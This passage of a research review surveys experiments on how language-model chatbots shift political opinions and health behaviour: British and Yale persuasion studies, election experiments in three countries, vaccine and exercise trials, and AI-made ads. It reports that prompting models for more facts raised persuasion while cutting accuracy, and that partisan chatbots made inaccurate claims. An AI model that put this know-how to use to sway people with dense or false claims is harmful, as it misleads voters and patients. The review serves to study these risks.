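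Personal data made even less difference than most of the prompts. The researchers tried adding participants' first ratings and written reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that came with nine further details such as age and party, and giving those details to the reward model. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added as much as one point in any experiment. This small benefit is consistent with the conflicting results of the earlier, smaller experiments. Participants could also tell the model about themselves during the conversation, which probably made the added data less useful.

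### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, to explain why some prompts and models were more persuasive. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Comparing the eight prompts, each extra claim per conversation went with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers then estimated how much of the variation between all their experimental conditions the number of claims could account for. They compared three statistical models of people's final ratings: one that ignored the conditions, one that knew how many claims to expect in each condition, and one that could also use everything else about the condition. The share explained is the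 improvement from the first to the second, divided by the improvement from the first to the third:

Share explained = (R² with claims − R² without) / (R² with everything − R² without)

Here R² is the fraction of variation in the ratings that a model predicts. It was 44% across all conditions and 75% for the commercial models. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, not between people, whose ratings differ mostly for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

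The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and telling a model to give evidence may also make it sound more confident or keep it closer to the subject. The figures also include clear exceptions. In the third experiment, the norms and debate prompts produced almost the same number of claims, but the debate prompt was 1.2 points more persuasive than the basic prompt, while the norms prompt was 0.9 points less persuasive. Facts about a policy may be more convincing than facts about who supports it. The next table compares the information prompt with the average of the other seven for each model in that experiment.

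| Model | Persuasive effect, others → information | Claims | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

Every model became more persuasive when it gave more information, but Grok-3 made by far the most claims and was still less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. The number of claims predicts how a change of prompt will affect one model's persuasiveness better than it predicts which of two models will be more persuasive.

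Participants' impressions fit the same explanation. They agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot when the chatbot used the prompts that persuaded them most. The correlation with persuasion was 0.90 for this rating and 0.77 for the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders, since no person can produce evidence as fast. Researchers tested this prediction in 2026.

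### The same prompt with newer models

The information prompt did not work as well in the next large test. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a Yale University study, reused the prompt word for word with seven newer models and 19,145 participants in August and November 2025. The issues were raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The effects are in percentage points of people who came to support the chatbot's side, so they can't be compared directly with points on a 0–100 scale.

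| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged across the models, the information prompt had no advantage. The paper concludes that it helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The harm to GPT is well supported, because GPT-4.1's loss was larger than chance would explain and GPT-5's was twice as large. But the gains for Claude and Grok are all within the margin of error. The GPT result conflicts with the British study, where GPT-4.5 gained more from the information prompt than any other model.

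A language model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with how much people were persuaded. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association. GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt, so the information prompt may have led it to use an effective strategy less. Chen and colleagues warn against treating these associations as causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees with it and to cite a lot of evidence to someone who doesn't, which would produce these associations even if suggesting an action had no effect and citing evidence was persuasive.

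The choice of topics may also matter. Many Americans have heard the arguments about the minimum wage for years, while the British list had hundreds of issues, and facts about many of them were more likely to be new to people. Running the Yale models on the British list would show whether the models or the topics made the difference, but nobody has done this yet.

Unlike the British experiments, the Yale ones also compared chatbots with campaign videos. On immigration, the chatbots persuaded 20.3% of people on average, compared with 13.5% for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. A technical fault ruined the minimum wage video, so the researchers adjusted an estimate from one of their earlier studies, which gave 5.9% for the video and 13.6% for the chatbots. Part of the chatbots' lead may come from the extra time people spent with them.

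### More claims and more errors

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim in the *Science* study from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the August one. Reward modelling lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points but hardly affected persuasion. The information prompt reduced accuracy in all four models in the third experiment.

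The fact-checkers saw only messages by the August version of GPT-4o, so nobody confirmed that the automatic ratings were equally good for other models. GPT-4.5 and the August GPT-4o scored 9 to 11 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, although the issues were the same, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments.

When told to provide more facts, the March GPT-4o made more claims and got a larger share of them wrong. With the other prompts, it made about two inaccurate claims per conversation. Tripling the number of claims at the same error rate would have raised that to six, but it made over ten. Presumably the model used the facts it knew best first and then had to use doubtful ones.

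None of this means that the errors did the persuading, and two tests suggest they didn't. In the first, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant. That is a weak test because the instruction changed so little. The second compared all the conditions, using both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones to predict persuasion. In the third experiment, the result was:

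Change in persuasion = 0.31 × extra claims − 0.30 × extra inaccurate claims

An extra accurate claim was therefore associated with 0.31 more points, and an extra inaccurate one with 0.01 more (0.31 − 0.30). No experiment showed an advantage for inaccurate claims after accounting for the total number of claims.

In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o became much worse at promoting a theory when it had to be accurate. This is probably because most policy questions have true evidence on both sides, so a persuader loses little there by leaving out false claims.

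### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the best model, prompt, training and use of personal data. They used a statistical model to predict the effect of every combination, using data that left out the conversations it was predicting for. They then examined the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Choosing conversations by prediction avoids picking ones that went well by luck.

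These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start, the shifts were 26.1 and 15.2 points. With the best combinations, the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt reached 15.5 points, averaged over conversations with and without reward modelling and personal data. Anyone could therefore get most of the 15.9 points by picking the right commercial model and telling it to use plenty of facts. If the effect faded at the same rate as it did for GPT-4o's conversations, about six points would be left after a month.

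## December 2025: chatbots in three national elections, and who was moved

Opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions on policy, because party loyalty and months of news coverage have already settled most of them. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. It appeared in *Nature* on the same day that the British study appeared in *Science*. *Nature* also released the referees' reports and the authors' replies, which show how much the paper changed during review.

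### The experiments and the shifts

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). The researchers randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that argued for Harris or for Trump. They also randomized whether the chatbot discussed the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that the participant considered most important. The chatbot received the participant's rating and intended vote. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about six minutes according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, and participants then answered the same questions again. In the week before the election, the team ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

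The election rows in the table show how far people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved towards that candidate. The Massachusetts row is an average over participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift (points out of 100) | Switched their stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, chatbot for Harris | 2,306 with the next row | 3.9 | about 1 in 25 across both rows |
| US, chatbot for Trump | – | 1.5 | – |
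| Canada | 1,530 | about 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| Poland | 2,118 | about 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | 501 | about 10 to 14 | – |

The election shifts come from a Cornell University account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The Massachusetts figure comes from Smithsonian magazine. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses the US results, reporting that Harris voters moved further. But the study's authors told the referees that the pro-Trump chatbot had, if anything, the smaller effect.

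David Rand, a senior author on both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, gave the vote-switching figures to the news agency AFP, whose report appeared in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. These figures probably exclude people who already backed the chatbot's candidate. Across all US participants, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4.

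The US experiment randomly assigned people to one of two partisan chatbots and had no group that chatted about something neutral. Its causal estimate is therefore the gap between the two groups, which was 3.1 percentage points in intended votes for Harris (95% interval 1.8 to 4.4). The separate shifts in the table are changes from before to after the chat, and some of that change could have happened without any persuasion. For example, someone who gives Trump 97 out of 100 might give him 93 a few minutes later through imprecision, but could raise the score by at most 3 points.

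Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of television advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That implies an effect of about one point for an advertisement, so the pro-Trump chatbot's effect was only about one and a half times as large. Lin and colleagues, in discussion text sent to the referees, called the effects "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US.

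About a third of the 3.9-point US effect, or 1.3 points, remained when 84% of the participants answered again an average of 41 days later. A similar share remained after a month in the British study. The researchers told participants the purpose of the study before election day to avoid influencing the result, so nobody knows whether any of them voted differently.

The conditions may have favoured the chatbots. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release, says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the methods text quoted in the replies, the researchers had told them the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. A campaign could not honestly say that about its own chatbot, and warnings of partisan bias make chatbots less persuasive.

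### Coding 27 strategies

The version the referees first read covered only the US and Massachusetts, and credited the chatbots' success to polite, factual and personalized argument. Lin and colleagues drew this conclusion by measuring how much the chatbots used each of 27 strategies and checking which ones went with larger shifts.

The researchers took 15 strategies from an existing review of political persuasion, leaving out those that concerned the messenger, a particular issue or the way an advertisement was produced. They then described the task to OpenAI's o1, asked what strategies it would use, and kept 16 of its 18 suggestions. Four strategies were on both lists. The final set includes citing evidence, telling stories, stirring up anger, calling the opponent names and telling people outright how to vote.

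The referees raised three objections to this analysis. The list mixed what a chatbot says with how it says it, although a chatbot can answer an objection politely or rudely. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and fact-based, so it was no surprise that they were. Above all, the analysis was only correlational. The authors had recognized part of this problem and dropped "address objections" from o1's list, because a chatbot can only do that when someone objects. The same problem affects other strategies. A curious participant who asks questions will get more facts, and may also be easier to persuade.

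In the Canadian and Polish experiments, the researchers prohibited some chatbots from using a particular strategy. In both countries, one version had to argue without facts or evidence. In Poland, another had to make arguments that would appeal to any voter instead of tailoring them, and a third received no advice on how to persuade.

Removing personalization made no significant difference, so the paper's emphasis moved from personalization to facts. The version without advice used nearly the same strategies as the standard one, though it told fewer stories, and persuaded people about as well. Its estimated effect was 1.8 points worse, with an interval from 6.3 points worse to 2.7 points better. These models therefore use politeness and evidence by default, which answers the objection about the instructions.

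The chatbots were much less persuasive when they were told not to use facts. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that the effect fell by about half in one of the trials. One referee doubted that the prompt made sense, because it also banned "rationality" and "critical thinking", and asked to see what such a chatbot wrote. The researchers supplied examples, one of which compares Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate in Canada, to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener.

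The ban also greatly reduced rebuttals and questions that make people think, according to the paper's measurements. The experiment therefore shows that evidence and reasoning matter together, but not how much the facts contribute on their own. Half of the effect survived when the chatbot was barred from using facts, so some of the standard effect probably comes from friendliness, mere attention to one candidate or participants' wish to be agreeable.

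Outsiders can't easily recheck the strategy coding. The researchers published their numerical data but share the conversations only on request, because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

### More false claims for candidates on the right

Lin and colleagues had an AI system from Perplexity rate the accuracy of the chatbots' claims, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one. When a referee asked whether this was specific to one model, the researchers generated opening messages with 12 models. Accuracy varied a lot between models, but the pro-Trump messages were consistently less accurate.

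Rand attributes the difference to the training data. Earlier studies have found that right-leaning users and politicians share more inaccurate information online, and he told 404 Media in *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that models trained on the internet would absorb the same pattern. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. The difference could also come from the particular candidates, since a chatbot defending a politician's record may repeat that politician's false claims. Three elections are too few to tell whether the candidates or their side of politics caused the difference.

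Some ratings also involve judgement. One chatbot argued that economic growth after Trump's tax reforms showed his competence, which Perplexity's system marked as inaccurate because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. Another chatbot was marked down for calling Harris's commitment to healthcare and immigration reform unwavering, when she had changed her position on several such issues. A rater with different politics might have called the first claim one-sided instead of false, so it matters that the balanced groups of ordinary people found the same pattern.

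The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Accuracy was unrelated to persuasion, and the less accurate pro-Trump chatbot was no more effective than the opposing chatbot. In the US, conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. However, the experiments in these elections did not randomize accuracy.

### Why opponents moved most

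In all three elections, people who started out against the chatbot's candidate moved further than those who already supported the candidate. The same pattern appeared in the British study.

Much of this difference arises because most of the Americans who already favoured the chatbot's candidate had put themselves at or very near the end of the scale. A Harris supporter at 2 can move only two points closer to Harris, while a Trump supporter at 98 can move 98. Imprecise answers add to the difference, because people near the end of a scale mostly drift inwards.

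Opponents of a candidate have probably also heard fewer of the arguments for that candidate. A committed Trump voter knows the case for Trump but may never have heard a patient account of Harris's record. In one conversation quoted by Myers and Rosenbluth, the chatbot told a Trump supporter about a children's justice bureau that Harris had created in California, and the supporter replied that Harris was starting to look trustworthy.

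Votes are a useful check on the ratings because they don't depend on how close someone is to the end of a scale. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot changed the stated votes of Harris and Trump supporters by similar amounts, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points. The interval runs from −2.0 to 1.7, so a real difference could still be nearly as large as the whole effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat opponents' larger movement on the rating scale as proof that campaigns would win more votes from them. One referee made the related point that a voter gives up nothing by moving from 100 to 98.

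People who oppose a position aren't always easier to persuade. Bai and colleagues' messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy, and some Trump supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment became firmer in their views. DebunkBot was least effective with the people most attached to their conspiracy theory. People who disagree but don't care much are probably the easiest to move on a 0–100 scale.

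### Familiar candidates and unfamiliar issues

The shifts were smallest for Trump and Harris and largest for the psychedelics measure, which most people had probably heard little campaigning about. Rand told 404 Media that people respond less to new evidence when they have already heard a lot, and that American media saturate voters with information about the candidates, while Canadian campaigns are short. Kalla and Broockman found that human campaigns also do better on ballot measures than in general elections.

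The comparison between countries is weaker support than it looks. In the US, the researchers told the chatbots both to win over opponents and to make them less likely to vote. Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that this could produce a mixed message. The researchers agreed that this might have reduced the effect, and removed the turnout instruction for the later experiments. Canada and Poland also have more than two main parties, which may make it easier to change sides. Attitudes to AI can't explain the gap, because the Canadians trusted AI less than the Americans did (42 against 54 out of 100) and still moved much further.

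### Knowledge, age, education and trust in AI

Lin and colleagues looked for other differences using causal forests, a method that repeatedly splits participants by their characteristics to find groups in which the treatment had a larger or smaller effect. At a referee's request, they labelled these analyses exploratory.

People who were more involved in politics moved less in every election experiment. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that those who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. This pattern fits the explanation based on prior exposure. There were some signs that older people moved less. Gender, education and race made no detectable difference.

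People who trusted AI more were also more persuadable, as with DebunkBot. Trust may be a cause, since DiGiuseppe and Robison reduced persuasion by making people suspicious of a chatbot's politics. However, their general warning about AI bias had almost no effect. Experience with AI is a less reliable predictor. In Canada, regular users of language models moved slightly more than others, but the difference was not significant, and in Poland it was smaller still. Fisher and colleagues had found that people who said they knew more about AI tended to move less. These results may not conflict, since people can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it goes wrong.

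All of these differences are modest. The chatbots still had significant effects on people who were highly involved in politics and on people who distrusted AI. This may help explain why personal data adds so little to persuasion, since a voter's age and education do little to predict how that voter will respond.

These experiments could also have missed real differences. The margin of error for a difference between two equal halves of a sample is twice that for the average effect, because each half contains fewer people and both estimates are uncertain. In the vote figures for the pro-Harris chatbot, the margin was 0.9 percentage points for the average effect and 1.9 for the difference between the two camps. Measuring such a difference as precisely as the average would take four times as many participants, so the lack of a detectable effect of education is weak evidence that education doesn't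 matter.

Participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people who join survey panels and agree to talk with an AI may be easier to persuade than those who don't. In addition, 151 of the 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions did not finish the study. The researchers were reassured that losses were equal in the two groups, but both groups faced a partisan chatbot, so people who dislike being argued with could have left both at the same rate. The researchers also expect campaigns to have particular trouble getting opponents to start a conversation, although opponents' ratings moved most.

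## 2021 to 2026: health messages and behaviour change

Health researchers can often check what people did, using vaccination records, step counters or scales, whereas election researchers have to rely on what people say about their votes because ballots are secret. Many studies of AI in health still measure only ratings or intentions, so the few that recorded behaviour are especially valuable.

### Early messages about COVID-19 vaccines

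In late December 2020, Altay, Hacquin and colleagues tested a chatbot on 701 people in France (*Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). Users chose questions from a menu, such as whether the vaccines were safe, and the chatbot, which was not a language model, gave prewritten answers that experts had checked. The control group read 93 words on how vaccines work.

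Of the 338 people who used the chatbot, 145 had a positive attitude to the vaccines beforehand and 199 did afterwards. The number who refused vaccination fell from 123 to 99. Relative to the control group, using the chatbot had a standardized effect of 0.23 on attitudes and 0.12 on intentions.

One to two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed significantly on either measure. A summary with the same title by The Communication Initiative gives the researchers' two explanations. The chatbot's effect may have lasted while heavy news coverage of the vaccination campaign brought the control group up to the same level, or it may have faded before the coverage raised both groups. The researchers lean towards the first explanation but can't tell from their data which is correct. Under either explanation, the chatbot at most sped up a change that news coverage would soon have produced anyway.

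*Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* adapted the French material for 716 British adults who were opposed or neutral. Some chose which questions to read about and others saw a random selection. Attitudes and intentions improved equally in both groups, so choosing the questions had no measurable benefit. Everyone read some of the material, so part of the improvement could be a demand effect.

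Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, used GPT-3 to write vaccination messages. The model, whose training data ended before the pandemic, made many mistakes. It produced 52 texts when given two official messages as examples, and only 16 were usable without editing. One text described a COVID-19 nasal spray that US regulators had supposedly approved.

The researchers picked ten of the good messages and compared them with ten from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Each of 852 Americans rated one message without knowing its source. GPT-3's messages scored higher for effectiveness and strength of argument. People who read them also had more positive attitudes to vaccination than people who read a CDC message. The difference was especially large among the unvaccinated, at 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. This result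 is partly due to the researchers selecting GPT-3's best messages, and the study didn't check whether participants later got vaccinated.

### Why a good rating is weak evidence

In Karinshak and colleagues' study, effectiveness ratings depended much more on whether the reader was vaccinated than on whether the message came from GPT-3 or the CDC. On a five-point scale, vaccinated people gave the messages an average of about 3.75 and unvaccinated people about 2.9. Ratings of GPT-3 and CDC messages differed by only 0.04 points among the vaccinated and 0.25 among the unvaccinated. A message can therefore score well because of ratings from people who have already done what it asks.

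Even when unvaccinated readers rate a message honestly, they are rating only the message. Whether they get vaccinated also depends on the price, the distance to a clinic and whether they remember to book.

In another experiment with 1,496 people, GPT-3's messages about the vaccine averaged 3.61 for effectiveness without a label and 3.28 with a label attributing them to AI, but attitudes to vaccination were similar whatever the label. Gallegos and colleagues later found that labels made no significant difference to opinions on policy. An AI label may therefore lower readers' regard for a text more than it lowers the text's influence on their opinions.

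Tailoring health messages with AI has had mixed results. The Social Science Research Council summarizes an experiment in which 1,435 US adults either read a correction of false beliefs about vaccines or were in a control group. AI-written corrections designed for extraverts reduced the false beliefs about as much as good generic ones, but did not improve general attitudes to vaccination. Corrections aimed at people with pseudoscientific beliefs did not work and sometimes backfired.

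### A chatbot against an official leaflet

Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) prevents most cervical cancers, but many parents put it off. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomized 1,297 parents in the US, Britain and Canada whose children were unvaccinated or might be. One group saw no message, one read official public health material, and two talked with GPT-4o. The reading and the conversations each lasted at least three minutes. One version of the chatbot wrote at its usual length, and the other was limited to three sentences per message. Both were given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

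Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within 12 months. They had given their first rating about a week earlier, which made it harder for them to guess what the researchers wanted. The table shows effects compared with no message.

| Material | Immediate effect on intention (d, 95% interval) | Significant at 15 days | Significant at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | yes | yes (d = 0.17) |
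| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | no | no |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | yes | no |

None of the three increased reported vaccinations by day 45 or led more American parents to click a link to book an appointment. Parents found the usual-style chatbot more empathetic than the official material and spent 69 seconds longer with it, but it was no more persuasive.

The official material's apparent advantage at 45 days is less certain than the table suggests, because a significant result in one group but not another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Also, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups started the session but left without giving a final rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Still, the trial doesn't support replacing a good leaflet with a three-minute chat.

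### From intention to vaccination

The results for the official material can show how a large gain in intention becomes a small gain in behaviour. Suppose 1,000 parents read the material and another 1,000 don't.

1. **Taking the ratings literally.** An immediate effect of d = 0.53 is at most 13 points on the 0–100 scale here. If the ratings were accurate probabilities, 130 more children would be vaccinated within a year.
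2. **Allowing for people who don't follow through.** Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in 2006 and found that interventions that raised intentions by d = 0.66 changed behaviour by d = 0.36, about 55% as much. That would reduce 0.53 to 0.29. About 9% of the children in the HPV trial had been vaccinated by day 45. Using the conversion from d to an odds ratio, an effect of 0.29 would raise 9% to 14.3%, or 53 more children.
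3. **Allowing for fading.** By day 45, the effect on intention was only 0.17. With the same 55%, the effect on behaviour is 0.09, which raises 9% to 10.5%, or 15 more children.

The last two figures cover only 45 days, so some of the drop from 130 is due to delay. The calculation also assumes that the 55% figure, which comes from other kinds of behaviour, applies to vaccination, but it still shows why the trial could easily find no effect on vaccinations. With about 230 parents per group still answering at day 45, the margin of error was roughly five percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 9% to 10.5% would take about 6,000 parents per group.

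### When a chatbot did increase vaccination

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) got a clearer result in China in 2024, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. They randomly assigned 180 school classes to two groups, so all participating parents in a class were in the same group. For two weeks, one group could use a GPT-4 chatbot that took its answers from a database of official information, including where and how to book a vaccination. The other group received usual care, which was any local promotion already under way. The final analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15.

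| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Booked or received the vaccine | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Received the vaccine | 1.3% | 0.1% |

For every 1,000 parents offered the chatbot, about 315 more consulted a professional, 53 more booked or obtained a vaccination, and 12 more had a vaccinated daughter at the end. The effect shrank at each step partly because parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the type most of them wanted often had a waiting list of six months or more.

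Willingness hardly differed between the groups, and it had fallen slightly in both. Since about seven in ten parents were willing from the start, the chatbot probably helped them act on a view they already held. This fits Fogg's idea that people act when they have motivation, ability and a prompt. A study that measured only intentions would therefore have missed the chatbot's benefit.

The reminders may have mattered as much as the conversations with the chatbot. Coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days, while the control group received no reminders. Reminders with a link to an ordinary web page might have achieved some of the same gain. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' own reports for bookings. About a fifth of the parents dropped out, at similar rates in both groups. If none of them had booked or vaccinated, the rates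 would still be 5.7% in the chatbot group and 1.5% in the control group.

Other trials that increased uptake also offered more than a single chat. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* tested a system that combined scripted messages with AI answers to questions. Its 374 participants in Hong Kong were 65 or older and could get the vaccine free. Those who used the system four times over three months had significantly higher uptake than those who received a standard chatbot message without answers to their questions. Sehgal and colleagues classify it as a hybrid or rule-based system, not a language model. *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) did use a language model to promote flu vaccination over three months, but did not randomize participants.

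### Smoking and cancer screening

Research on language models and smoking is at an earlier stage. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, had 106 smokers talk with a chatbot that drew out their own reasons for quitting. An automated assessment found that 98% of its replies met the standards of this counselling method, a higher share than for human counsellors. Participants rated it less empathetic than people typically rate human counsellors. The main outcome was participants' confidence in their ability to quit, measured before the chat and a week later, which doesn't show whether they smoked less.

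No randomized trial appears to have measured how many smokers quit after talking with a language model. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, tested their service with 23 people, but only to see whether it was practical and acceptable. In *Chatting your way to quitting*, 18.6% of participants stayed off cigarettes continuously, but there was no randomized control group, so it is unclear how many would have quit without the chatbot. A randomized trial is feasible, since a Spanish team had already compared a chatbot with usual care among 513 smokers by 2022, according to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*.

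The evidence on language models and bowel cancer screening is also limited to intentions. In an earlier trial by Sehgal's group, a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange. No randomized trial of a language model appears to have counted completed tests.

Korostoff-Larsson, King and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Informed Text Messaging to Promote Colon Cancer Screening*, randomized 1,275 adults who had just been prescribed a stool test to receive either automated text messages or phone calls from nurses. Within 21 days, 58.9% of the text group had completed the test, compared with 49.2% of the phone group. A screening chatbot would have to outperform these simpler messages to be worth its extra cost.

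### Exercise and diabetes prevention

Exercise apps can measure behaviour directly, because a phone or watch can count steps. *Bloom* (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to use a fitness app for four weeks, either with or without a language model as coach. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), people with the coach used the app five times as much, and their satisfaction and attitudes to exercise changed more. Average physical activity was about the same in both groups.

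The previous trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* indicates how large an effect to expect from an automated assistant. The assistant used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own choices, and the paper does not describe it as a language model. Among 7,711 participants, those given the assistant increased their daily steps by about 286 more than the control group in the first month and about 201 more in the second. These gains are around 5% and 4% of the average before the trial, which was about 5,600 steps. Participants given either of two versions that did not learn gained fewer than 80 steps over the control group.

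If step counts in *Bloom* varied as much as in this larger trial, a comparison of two groups of 27 would have a margin of error of about 1,000 steps before any adjustment for earlier activity, so it would almost certainly miss a gain of 286 steps. Larger trials are planned, including a randomized trial of an exercise assistant described by Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues in *MoveMentor* (2025). *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) still describes the longer-term effect of coaching by language models as underexplored.

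The longest comparison between an automated coach and human ones is a 2025 diabetes prevention trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues. The researchers referred 368 overweight or obese adults with raised blood sugar to either an AI programme or trained remote coaches. The AI programme used an app and a digital scale, and sent personalized recommendations and notifications without human coaching, according to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*.

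After 12 months, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a target based on weight, blood sugar and physical activity. The trial tested whether the AI was acceptably close to the coaches, not whether it was better. Its results are compatible with the AI being up to 8.2 percentage points worse. Both groups had a programme, so the trial can't show how many people would have met the target without one.

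*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found no other randomized trial on the subject. It reports that more people started and finished the AI programme than the human one. Since no more of them met the target, the AI programme may have been slightly less effective for each person who started it, but made up for this by reaching more people. The programme was an app with notifications. The review's evidence on chatbots comes from two small studies, which mostly measured whether people used the chatbots and found them useful.

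## 2023 to 2026: advertising, sales, and synthetic images, video and voices

Health trials with a few hundred participants are often too small to show whether a message changed what people did. Online advertisers rarely have this problem, because platforms record whether someone clicked each time an advertisement appears, and a large platform shows billions of advertisements. Advertisers usually measure the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared. A click is a real but small action, and most people who click buy nothing.

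### Advertisements made with AI

Taboola places advertisements on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 it gave all its English-language advertisers a free tool for making images with Stable Diffusion 2, now an old image generator. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) found 1,186 sets of advertisements, 4,633 in total. Each set contained versions of an advertisement that an advertiser had created on the same day within one campaign, some with AI images and some with human-made ones.

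Within the sets, AI images got about 7% fewer clicks, with an interval from 19% fewer to 6% more, so there was no clear difference. Overall, the advertisements with AI images had a higher click-through rate, 0.76% compared with 0.65% for those without, but totals can be misleading when some advertisers use AI more than others. For example, a travel company might get clicks 1% of the time and a bank 0.5%, whatever images they use. If the travel company accounts for 90% of the views of AI images and the bank for 90% of the views of human-made ones, AI images will average 0.95% and human-made images 0.55%.

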